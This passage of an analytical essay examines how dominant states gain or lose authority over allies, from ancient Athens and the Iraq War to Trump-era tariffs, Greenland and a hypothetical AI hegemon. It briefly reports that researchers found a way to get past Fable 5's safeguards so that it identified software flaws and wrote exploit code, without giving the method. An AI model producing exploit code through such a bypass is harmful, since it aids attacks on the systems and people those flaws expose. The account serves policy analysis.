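One refusal therefore lowers confidence in the government about twice as much as one act of cooperation raises it. Allies learn very little from cooperation that requires no sacrifice from the leader. If exploitative governments would cooperate 80 percent of the time, perhaps because the council never stops them from doing anything, cooperation would raise confidence only to 63 percent.

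### Exploitation, failure and competition

Athens lost its allies mainly by exploiting them. A dominant state can also lose authority by failing to protect its subordinates. In 1939 Australia's prime minister held that a British declaration of war bound his country. In December 1941, as Japanese troops advanced on Singapore, a later prime minister, John Curtin, wrote that Australia looked to America, "free of any pangs" about its ties to Britain. Singapore fell seven weeks later. In 1951 Australia signed a defense treaty with the United States and New Zealand that left Britain out. Most Australians still felt close to Britain, but Britain could no longer defend them.

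Australia could turn away from Britain partly because it had another state to turn to. Cooley and Nexon (2020), in *Exit from Hegemony*, argue that challenges from rival powers, weaker states and cross-border movements all helped undo past orders, including Spain's and the Soviet Union's. Cooley explained how this applies to the United States in an interview, *Beyond Hegemony* (Center on National Security, 2020). In the 1990s, a government that needed an emergency loan had to accept Western conditions because Western-led institutions had a near monopoly on emergency lending. China, the Gulf monarchies and others have since broken that monopoly.

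Kyrgyzstan took advantage of this in 2009. In February its president obtained about $2 billion in Russian loans and aid in Moscow, then announced there that he would close the American air base at Manas. In June he let the Americans stay after they agreed to raise the annual rent from $17.4 million to $60 million.

A rival can also weaken a dominant state's judgments without anyone openly defying them. Cooley gives the example of election monitoring. In the 1990s it became normal for governments to let Western-backed observers watch their elections. Many still do, but some also invite observers from organizations led by Russia or China, and these observers approve elections that the Western-backed ones criticize.

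Cooley and Nexon explain very well how a leading state loses influence. It is less clear that the state also loses authority, because a government that sells its cooperation to the highest bidder probably never felt a duty to cooperate. Kyrgyzstan changed its price in 2009 without apparently giving up any belief in such a duty. Competition may even protect subordinate states, because a dominant state has more reason to restrain itself when they can leave.

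### Iraq in 2003

In March 2003 the United States and Britain gave up trying to get a Security Council resolution authorizing war with Iraq, and invaded. Mexico and Chile, then members of the Council, would not promise their votes, although both are in the region where Lake finds American authority almost everywhere. Canada also stayed out of the war.

The White House listed almost 50 countries as supporters. Among them were the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Palau and Costa Rica, which have no armed forces. Costa Rica left the list in 2004 after its constitutional court ruled against the government's support for the war. Only Britain, Australia and Poland sent ground troops to join the United States in the invasion itself. Lake expects subordinates to make such symbolic gestures, so the list gives his argument some support, but the refusals came from much larger subordinates.

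Lake saw the Iraq War as an attempt to claim authority that other states had not granted. The Bush administration asserted a right to attack countries that might become dangerous later, and expected its allies to follow. In a 2010 article, *Making America Safe for the World*, Lake argued that the United States should repair its authority by using multilateral institutions to constrain itself more tightly. Tucker and Hendrickson (2004) had similarly argued in *The Sources of American Legitimacy* that the war had undermined Washington's commitment to international law, its acceptance of consensus decision-making, its reputation for moderation and its identification with peace.

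Some American officials seem to have wanted obedience through fear. *The Retreat from Westphalia* (Nathan 2008) quotes a summary of Vice President Cheney's reasoning that says the invasion of Iraq was meant to make an example of Saddam Hussein for anyone tempted to "flout the authority of the United States". "Authority" here evidently means what this literature calls coercion. The example had mixed results. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear program in December 2003, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

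The Iraq War did less lasting damage to American authority than many critics expected. France, which had led the opposition, rejoined NATO's integrated military command in 2009. One possible reason is that Europeans blamed George W. Bush more than the United States, and he had left office. Another is that Europeans had resented American power before the war and had always cooperated anyway. Kagan recalled in Foreign Affairs (2008) that the French foreign minister Hubert Védrine was rejecting a "politically unipolar world" in the 1990s.

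### Pressure on allies in 2025 and 2026

In 2003 subordinate states objected to the US invasion of Iraq, but in Trump's second term much of the American pressure fell on the subordinates themselves. *The Postwar Liberal International Order in Transition* recounts that Trump began by putting tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China to get concessions on drugs and migration. Canada and Mexico already had a trade agreement with the United States, which Trump had signed in his first term. In April 2025 he announced tariffs on nearly every country.

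Goddard and Newman (2025), in *Further Back to the Future*, point out that with these tariffs, a government that refused a deal would no longer keep its old terms of trade. This is coercion by Krasner's definition, because the United States had taken away the status quo and countries signed to avoid something worse.

Allies complained a great deal, but what they did was mixed:

| | Moved away from Washington | Gave way or kept close |
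|---|---|---|
| Canada | Made a trade deal with China in January 2026 | Dropped a tax on large technology firms in June 2025 |
| Denmark | Chose a European air-defense system over the American Patriot in September 2025 | Decided to buy 16 more American F-35 jets in October 2025 |
| European Union | Prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods during the Greenland crisis | Accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most exports in July 2025 |

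They gave way more readily on money than on territory. Trump had said for years that he wanted Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. In January 2026 several European countries sent small groups of soldiers there for a Danish-led exercise. Trump threatened to impose tariffs on eight of them, including Denmark, until they agreed to a sale. Denmark refused to discuss selling. Within days Trump ruled out using force, dropped the tariff threat and announced a framework for further talks. European resistance may have changed his mind, but American share prices had also just fallen sharply.

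The United States threatened Denmark, an ally, to get control of Greenland, even though it could already do most of what it said it needed to do there. A 1951 agreement gave it extensive military rights on the island, and Denmark had offered to let it expand its presence. Tabatabai and Drennan (2026) argue in *Understanding Trump's Coercive Foreign Policy* that this reliance on coercion undermines the trust that makes allied promises credible, even though the worst of the crisis seemed to be over by February.

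In the Gulf, the problem was American protection. In September 2025 Israel bombed a building in Qatar, which hosts the largest American base in the Middle East, and American forces did not stop it. Eight days later Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defense agreement with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. The two countries had been discussing the agreement since well before the attack, so the attack can't have been the only reason for it. Saudi Arabia also obtained a new defense agreement from the United States that November, which suggests that it wanted an additional protector more than a replacement for the United States.

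### Venezuela and the new strategy

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to stand trial. Venezuela had been defying Washington for two decades, so its own reaction is weak evidence about American authority. Its neighbors' reactions are more relevant, because Lake thinks they can make it legitimate to punish a state that breaks the rules. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay jointly condemned the operation, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, celebrated it. President Johnson worked hard to get the Organization of American States to endorse his 1965 intervention in the Dominican Republic, but Trump didn't ask it to endorse the Venezuelan operation.

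A month earlier the administration had published a National Security Strategy that announced a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine. The United States would prevent rivals from outside the hemisphere from placing forces or controlling strategically vital assets there. This resembles the strategic denial in the Compacts of Free Association, but Micronesia signed a treaty and received money for it, while no Latin American government signed the corollary.

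In the same document, the administration said that the United States would no longer hold up the world order like Atlas, and told wealthy allies to take primary responsibility for their own regions. Skidelsky (2026), in *What comes after America's retreat*, sees American hegemony in retreat, "masked by bluster". In Ikenberry's terms, Latin Americans had more reason to fear domination, while Europeans, except for Denmark, which had reason to fear both, had more reason to fear abandonment.

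### Was it always coercion?

The New York Times opinion column *The United States Is No Longer the Leader of the Free World* describes American leadership under Trump as having moved "from authority to domination". This is the most natural reading of these events under Lake's theory. Others think there was little authority to lose. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls Trump's conduct towards Venezuela and Greenland a "distillation" of how the United States has long behaved, without the universal principles it used to cite. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, similarly argues that nostalgia for a liberal order leaves out the violence and coercion used to build it.

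Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, took a position between the two at Davos in January 2026. *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026) quotes him as saying that the idea of a rules-based order was "partially false", since the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them, but that American hegemony had helped to provide public goods such as open sea lanes. He urged middle powers to stop pretending and to work together. Four days earlier, his government had agreed to cut tariffs on a limited number of Chinese electric cars in return for lower Chinese tariffs on Canadian farm products. When Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Canadian goods over the deal, Carney said that Canada did not intend to pursue a free trade agreement with China.

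Canada's retreat doesn't show whether American authority had turned into coercion or had been coercion all along, because a country that sends most of its exports to the United States has to give way in either case. Intelligence sharing is better evidence, because Washington can't easily extract it by threats. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said they had become more careful about what they shared with the United States. In November CNN reported that Britain had stopped passing on intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered American strikes on them illegal. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the story false. If it was true, one of America's closest allies withheld help because it thought the United States had no right to carry out the strikes. Realists would find that difficult to explain by the distribution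 of power, which had hardly changed.

The Lowy Institute's reading is largely right for Guatemala or the Dominican Republic. It is much less convincing for western Europe, where governments had told American troops to leave and the troops had left. An American president's threat to take a NATO ally's territory was new there.

### Tribute and personal rule

Goddard and Newman think both readings focus too much on states. In what they call a neo-royalist order, the main actors are cliques, small networks of relatives, loyalists and wealthy backers around a single ruler. A clique uses the state's power to extract money and displays of deference, and it justifies its rule by claiming that the ruler has exceptional qualities. It treats a few other cliques as its equals and everyone else as inferior. This could explain why Trump has been much more respectful towards Vladimir Putin than towards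 Canada, which he has suggested should become an American state.

Some of their evidence fits well. Qatar's royal family gave Trump's administration a luxury aircraft for use as Air Force One. Vietnam's government reportedly let the Trump Organization bypass normal permitting for a $1.5 billion development while the country faced high American tariffs. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, referred to Trump as "Daddy". Business Report (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the only thing that can stop him is "my own morality, my own mind".

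Other evidence fits neo-royalism less well. Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from certain chip sales in China, and this money would go to the Treasury, not to Trump's family. The administration's demand that allies spend more on defense is also hard to explain as a way to enrich a clique. Watkins, in *Trump Abroad*, warns against overstating Trump's personal role, since much of the executive's work goes on without him. Goddard and Newman themselves present neo-royalism as an ideal type and don't predict that it will prevail.

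The neo-royalist account describes how a ruler tries to look legitimate, but doesn't show that anyone believes he is. At Davos, Carney borrowed a story from the Czech dissident Václav Havel about a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his window to avoid trouble. Rutte may be flattering Trump for the same reason. If so, neo-royalism is coercion with more ceremony, and the deals foreign leaders made to please Trump should unravel once he leaves office.

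### Overdue payment or wasted influence

Defenders of the policy describe it as a fairer division of costs. Stephen Miran, then chairman of Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, argued in April 2025 that the United States provides the world with military protection and a reserve currency, and that both are expensive for Americans. He suggested that other countries could contribute by accepting tariffs without retaliating, spending more on defense, or writing checks to the Treasury.

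This argument is consistent with Lake's theory. If subordinates gain a lot from protection, a dominant state can ask them to pay more for it and still leave them better off than they would be alone. The policy's supporters can also point out that decades of polite requests for higher European defense spending had achieved little. But demanding Denmark's territory had nothing to do with sharing burdens. Denmark was already spending about 3 percent of its GDP on defense in 2025 and had lost more than 40 soldiers in Afghanistan.

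Lake argues that Trump is squandering America's long-run influence. He worries that allies such as South Korea and Saudi Arabia will act on their own in regions where the United States has important interests, that partners will make side deals with China, and that some may build nuclear weapons and drag the United States into wars. Canada has since made a small deal with China, but no ally has built nuclear weapons. Lake defends alliances here for the influence and control they give the United States, an argument a realist could accept without believing in authority between states.

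A future president could drop the tariffs and the claim to Greenland, and France's return to NATO's military command suggests that allies can forgive a lot. But American voters elected Trump twice, so allies now have to judge the next few governments as well as the one in office. Good conduct by one president will reassure them less than it once did, and they may want limits that later presidents would find harder to undo.

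In 377 BC, while organizing a new alliance against Sparta, Athens issued a decree promising its former allies that it would collect no tribute, install no garrisons and let no Athenian own land in allied territory. Dozens of cities eventually joined. Athens then collected payments under another name and put garrisons in some cities. In 357 BC Chios, Rhodes, Cos and Byzantium rebelled, and two years later Athens had to let them leave the alliance.

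## Could a state with a decisive lead in AI hold legitimate authority?

Athens lost its allies because it was too weak to hold them by force. A state with a large enough lead in AI might never become that weak. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* describes a scenario in which the United States develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and produces about 99 percent of the world's output, with military power to match. This would make it an AI hegemon, a state with lasting superiority over all others. It could coerce other countries, but it is unclear why they would think it had a right to command them.

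### No state has such a lead today

The United States leads in AI, but China is a serious competitor. Segal calls the AI world bipolar in *The AI Balance of Power*. In 2024 the United States had 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. By May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power used to train and run AI, and China had 15 percent. China also trains close to half of the world's best AI researchers. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but they show how far everyone else trails the two leaders.

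The gap between models is harder to measure than the gap in hardware because it depends on the task. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a test of whether other models could find the software flaws that Fable 5, the American company's new model, had found according to a security report. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that usually lets anyone download its models, found them too. But the test was fairly easy, and Anthropic wanted to show that Fable had done nothing unusual. The company also claims that its restricted model, Mythos 5, finds and exploits such flaws better than any other model. So open models may be close behind on routine security work but far behind on the most dangerous kind.

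A lead in AI doesn't automatically bring military superiority either. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the American military used the most advanced AI models available on an unprecedented scale in the war with Iran. Iranian drones still hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and the United States had to ask its allies for warships. China and Russia also have nuclear weapons, which no AI system has made useless.

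### What order could an AI hegemon supply?

Cyber defense is the service closest to what Lake means by order. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank or a hospital fix them before criminals get in. If the hegemon's engineers repaired a flaw in a widely used program, any country could install the update without conceding anything. But the hegemon could give some countries early access to the model itself and withhold it from others.

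Countries may want access to leading AI models most when it is hardest to get. In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, Leicht expects that they may need nearly the best models to defend against AI attacks, while the states that control those models guard them closely. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* similarly points out that a leading state that thinks AI decides wars will want to keep it from third parties.

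The hegemon could instead defend other countries itself by running its model inside their networks. This would give it more control than a naval base does, because a system that protects a finance ministry's computers can probably also read the ministry's email.

The same model could also attack those computers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against American adversaries. If the hegemon were the main danger to a country, it would be demanding something in return for not attacking, which is extortion. It would be providing order only if the country would face the danger without it, as with criminal gangs or a hostile neighbor.

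### What would it still need from others?

Today's AI leaders depend on many other countries. A Dutch company, ASML, alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) also lists minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Indonesia as inputs. The Gulf states offer cheap energy and sites for data centers. AI companies also need customers. Forethought, a research organization, argues that most of what makes AI economically useful is outside the United States, so much of the gain could go to other countries if they kept their access.

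These needs give leverage to middle powers, countries such as Japan or the Netherlands that are influential but can't match the superpowers. Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026) recommend that middle powers find a supply-chain chokepoint, an input that the leader can't easily get elsewhere. They think a chokepoint would be valuable in almost every technological future.

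It might not stay valuable, though, because a hegemon whose AI could design chip-making machines, and whose robots could build them, would need ASML less every year. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* advises friendly democracies to use the fact that the United States needs their help to beat China. That is good advice until someone wins. If the United States won, it would no longer need the help, and its allies would have only its promise to keep sharing, so they would do better to ask beforehand for things they could keep.

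### Would restraint still pay?

In the simple model of restraint, the dominant state chooses between 2 a year and a single gain of 8. If it gets r every year after its subordinates withdraw their consent, restraint pays when

2/(1 − d) ≥ 8 + r × d/(1 − d), or d ≥ 6/(8 − r)

where d is the discount factor, which measures how much it values the future. The more it can get without consent, the more patient it has to be.

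AI could raise r a great deal. Ruling people without their consent has always required soldiers, informers and officials, who may themselves stop obeying, as the Petrograd garrison did in 1917. Drones don't mutiny, and a state that can use AI to read every message needs few informers. The old argument that nobody can coerce a whole population for long is based on the assumption that people do the coercing.

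But AI could also make it cheaper to rule with consent. If the yearly return from restraint is R instead of 2, the condition becomes d ≥ (8 − R)/(8 − r):

| Yearly return with consent (R) | Yearly return without consent (r) | Lowest d at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 2 | None |
| 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.83 |

The gap between R and r is the value of willing cooperation to the dominant state. That value is high at present, because nobody can easily force an ally to share its best intelligence or invent better machines. If AI systems did nearly all the intelligence gathering and invention, the dominant state would lose little by doing without its subordinates' goodwill, and r would come close to R. A dominant state confident of keeping its lead would be more patient (a higher d), which favors restraint, but patience makes no difference once r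 equals R.

The optimistic argument is that if a dominant state can provide order with fewer resources, subordinates should have to give up less sovereignty in return. Lake makes a similar point about the American bases in Panama. Suppose order is worth 10 to a subordinate, independence is worth 5, and each unit of authority the subordinate gives up is a loss of 1 to it and a gain of 2 to the dominant state. If the dominant state spends 4 on protection, it needs at least two units of authority to break even. If AI halves that spending, one unit is enough.

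The subordinate would still concede up to five units rather than go without order. How much it actually concedes depends on whether another protector would demand less. Competition between China and the United States might reduce their demands, but an AI hegemon would have no competitor. If the hegemon also made independence so dangerous that it was worth only one unit, the subordinate would concede up to nine. Providing order with fewer resources would therefore allow the hegemon to offer a better deal, but without a competitor it would not need to.

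### Could it bind itself?

A hegemon could promise subordinate states permanent access to its models, but it could break that promise. A stronger commitment would be to give them copies of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to run on their own computers. The hegemon could then no longer cut a country off by sending an email, and would have to attack or threaten it instead. Like withdrawing troops from a base, this changes what each side physically controls.

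The hegemon risks having the copies stolen or used against it, and subordinates are left with copies that go out of date. Forethought suggests a weaker arrangement, in which middle powers host secure data centers for AI companies in return for guaranteed access. This would help only if the host could keep the system running without the company's permission.

A supplier can also degrade a service without openly withdrawing it. Gupta calls this a soft kill switch. Her examples include slower responses, slightly less accurate answers and an older version of the model. She compares the problem to India's French-made Rafale fighters. France kept the source code, so India needs French permission to add its own weapons. Slightly worse answers would be much harder to notice than a missing radar feature. This is a serious problem for Lake's theory, in which subordinates restrain a dominant state by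 recognizing an abuse and withdrawing their consent together.

Domestic law might restrain the hegemon, but mostly for the benefit of its own companies and citizens. In March 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction in one court, but another declined to suspend the designation. Gupta notes that a foreign army that relied on the same model would have had no comparable recourse.

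### Could subordinates leave?

A country could try to build everything itself. Tugendhat and Ahlberg argue in *The Two Empires of AI* that this takes a small group of exceptional researchers and enormous amounts of energy and capital, and that only the United States and China have all three. Britain had the researchers, but Google bought their best-known company, DeepMind, in 2014. India has installed more than 38,000 GPUs under its national AI program, but Gupta points out that all of them are foreign and that 90 percent of India's AI computing runs on American servers.

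Buying from a rival is easier, at least for now. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) predicts that many states will keep hedging between Washington and Beijing, as they have for decades. Hedging lets a country choose whom to depend on, though Chinese companies also answer to their government, since a national law requires them to help its security services. Countries would lose even this choice if one state became an AI hegemon.

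Open models would then be the most practical way out, because nobody can recall a model that a country has already downloaded. How good an alternative they are depends on what Winter-Levy and colleagues call the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap or open ones. They combine it with the speed of AI progress to get four scenarios. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. The other three, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", cover the remaining combinations. For authority between states, the combinations have different consequences:

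| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Leaving is very costly, and a copy of the leader's model soon goes out of date | Countries can leave, but have to keep changing systems |
| Slow progress | Leaving is costly, but a copy stays useful for years | The leader has little to withhold |

An AI hegemon would most likely emerge in Chokepoint World, where it would have the most to offer and other countries would lose the most by refusing. Their acceptance would therefore be very weak evidence that they thought its rule was rightful.

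### Would consent won by AI persuasion count?

A state with a decisive lead in AI might not have to wait for people to accept its authority. It could use its models to argue for that authority continuously, in every language, and to adapt the argument to each listener. If legitimacy means only that people believe they ought to obey, consent won this way counts, just as consent won through schools and newspapers always has.

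The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't support a ruler if the ruler's own coercive power produced it. This is a reason to discount some acceptance produced by AI persuasion, but not all of it. A Palauan who asks a chatbot about the American defense veto and gets an accurate account of the arguments on both sides is better able to judge it. One useful test is whether people would keep a belief after learning who had produced it and how. Another is whether the ruler's opponents could reach the same people with equally good tools, which they couldn't if the ruler controlled all the best models.

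The source of the belief also affects how the hegemon behaves. In the model of restraint, consent protects subordinates because they can withdraw it. If the hegemon could talk them back into consenting one year after each abuse, it would get 8, 0, 8, 0 and so on. This averages 4 a year, compared with 2 from restraint, and the hegemon would gain more from abuse however patient it was.

American occupiers also shaped Japanese beliefs about war after 1945, but they couldn't keep adjusting those beliefs, which later hindered American policy. A belief that can limit the hegemon in this way is worth calling legitimacy. If the hegemon could revise the belief whenever it became inconvenient, people would still obey willingly, but their obedience would not protect them.

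### The access order of June 2026

The United States demonstrated this kind of power on a small scale in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the public. Mythos 5, which had fewer, was available only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program. Less than two weeks before the government stepped in, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. In early June, after weeks of negotiations, it also offered access to the European Union.

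On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control order covering two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

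The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same. Its own tests later supported this, though the company had a stake in the result.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to people from every country. It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model, since the user never sees the weights. On 18 June members of Congress wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about the order, which *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*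 (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) describes as a significant new use of export-control powers. A company sued five days later.

Allied governments lost access along with everyone else. The EU lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic had offered it. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, who listed "international partners and allies" among those whose security the government was putting first, and ended her message with "America First. Always." Leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met in France the following week. teiss' *Anthropic's Mythos shutdown highlights growing role of AI export controls* reported that they were discussing how trusted allies might get access to advanced American models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, also met Anthropic's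 chief executive, Dario Amodei, during the summit.

The government restored access first to American companies and federal agencies, letting more than 100 of them use Mythos again on 26 June, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the government's letter, which also covered those organizations' foreign employees. A French engineer at one of those companies could therefore use Mythos even though the French government still could not.

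The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos to its foreign partners. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, and it promised the US government earlier access to future models for testing. In the letter lifting the controls, quoted by the law firm Spencer Fane, the department reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required.

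### Authority over a company, power over allies

The clearest evidence of authority in this episode is Anthropic's response. The company obeyed an order it thought mistaken, and it said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models, though through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Someone who accepts a ruler's right to command but disputes a particular command might behave this way. Fear would explain the behavior equally well, since the letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

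Allied governments received no command, so most of the usual tests of authority can't be applied, such as whether they complied when it was burdensome or when nobody was watching. The case wasn't quite coercion either, because the United States made no demand of them. It fits the republican idea of domination better, since the United States could cut them off at will and they had no right to a hearing beforehand.

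Lake could reply that no treaty entitled anyone to Mythos and that a state may keep dangerous technology at home. This is a good defense of the June order, because Fable had been available for three days and few people could have come to depend on it. The defense would be much weaker if hospitals and air forces had used the model for years, because withdrawing it would then leave them far worse off than if they had never had it.

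The G7 discussions would presumably leave the United States to decide which allies are trusted. Governments that want access have an obvious reason to go along with this, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they are starting to accept US authority. It would be good evidence of authority if a country with its own copy of the model switched it off when Washington asked, even though Washington could not punish a refusal.

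A private company controlled the service, which makes it harder to say whose power this was. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to attack Russian ships in Crimea because Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to provide service there. In 2026, by contrast, the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of Iran at the White House's request. A foreign government that depends on such companies has to worry about their decisions as well as the American president's.

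According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic declined in September to give Britain's AI Security Institute its next Mythos model before release, although it gave similar American bodies access. The institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards a few months earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* added that the EU's cybersecurity agency didn't have the new model either. The June order had ended by then, so an American promise of restraint would be incomplete unless it also bound American companies.

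### Bargains on offer

Washington has also offered something closer to Lake's exchange. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025, promotes packages of American chips, data centers, models and software to foreign buyers. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, with Japan and South Korea among the signatories. *Войната за AI могъщество*, a Bulgarian summary of an essay in Foreign Affairs, explains that the United States expects its partners to follow American export restrictions and rely less on Chinese technology in return for access. In Lake's terms, a partner that accepted such a binding duty would be in an economic zone.

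Partners give up some freedom under these terms, but it is less clear what they can count on in return. The June order applied to Japanese and South Korean users just as it did to Chinese ones. After the order, the University of Surrey advised mid-sized countries, among other things, to negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This is sensible, because the American government can override a company's contract. A guarantee would be more convincing if it required notice and consultation before a cutoff, or let partners keep a working copy while they disputed the cutoff.

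Some countries may still find a lopsided bargain worthwhile. Chatham House, using the United Arab Emirates as an example, argues that aligning with an AI superpower can be the most rational choice for a state that faces acute threats or lacks technical capacity. Such a state gets the best technology without paying to develop it, but has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that middle powers together can preserve meaningful technological choice. Subordinates in Lake's theory gain the same advantage by acting together. Such a coalition will be hard to form because the Netherlands and South Korea have something the leaders need and might get better terms on their own, while the countries that need a coalition more have less to contribute to it.

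The historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google head Eric Schmidt (2026) take a darker view in their Foreign Affairs essay, which appeared in Russian as *Гегемония в кредит* ("Hegemony on Credit"). They argue that the United States and China have each built something that future historians may call a new kind of empire. They define an empire as a polity whose power extends over large territories and peoples without their explicit consent. In their view, the two countries could make all others dependent even without building alliances or coercing anyone.

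Their account explains dependence well, but it is possible to depend on a state without being ruled by it. A Brazilian company that runs on an American model depends on the United States every day, yet may never receive an order from it. Their definition also leaves out consent, so we can't use it to judge whether an AI empire could acquire authority. They do observe that the longest-lived empires relied on informal cooperation with local elites and that brutal ones tended not to last, but this would no longer be very reassuring if AI made such elites unnecessary.

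Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt also suspect that the race may depend less on who first builds very powerful AI than on who can pay for it. They cite as a warning HMS Dreadnought, the battleship Britain launched in 1906. It made the rest of the British fleet obsolete, gave Germany a chance to catch up and helped to double British naval spending between 1900 and 1914. If leading in AI is as expensive as they think, American companies will for years need foreign investors and customers, who can ask for guarantees before they commit their money.
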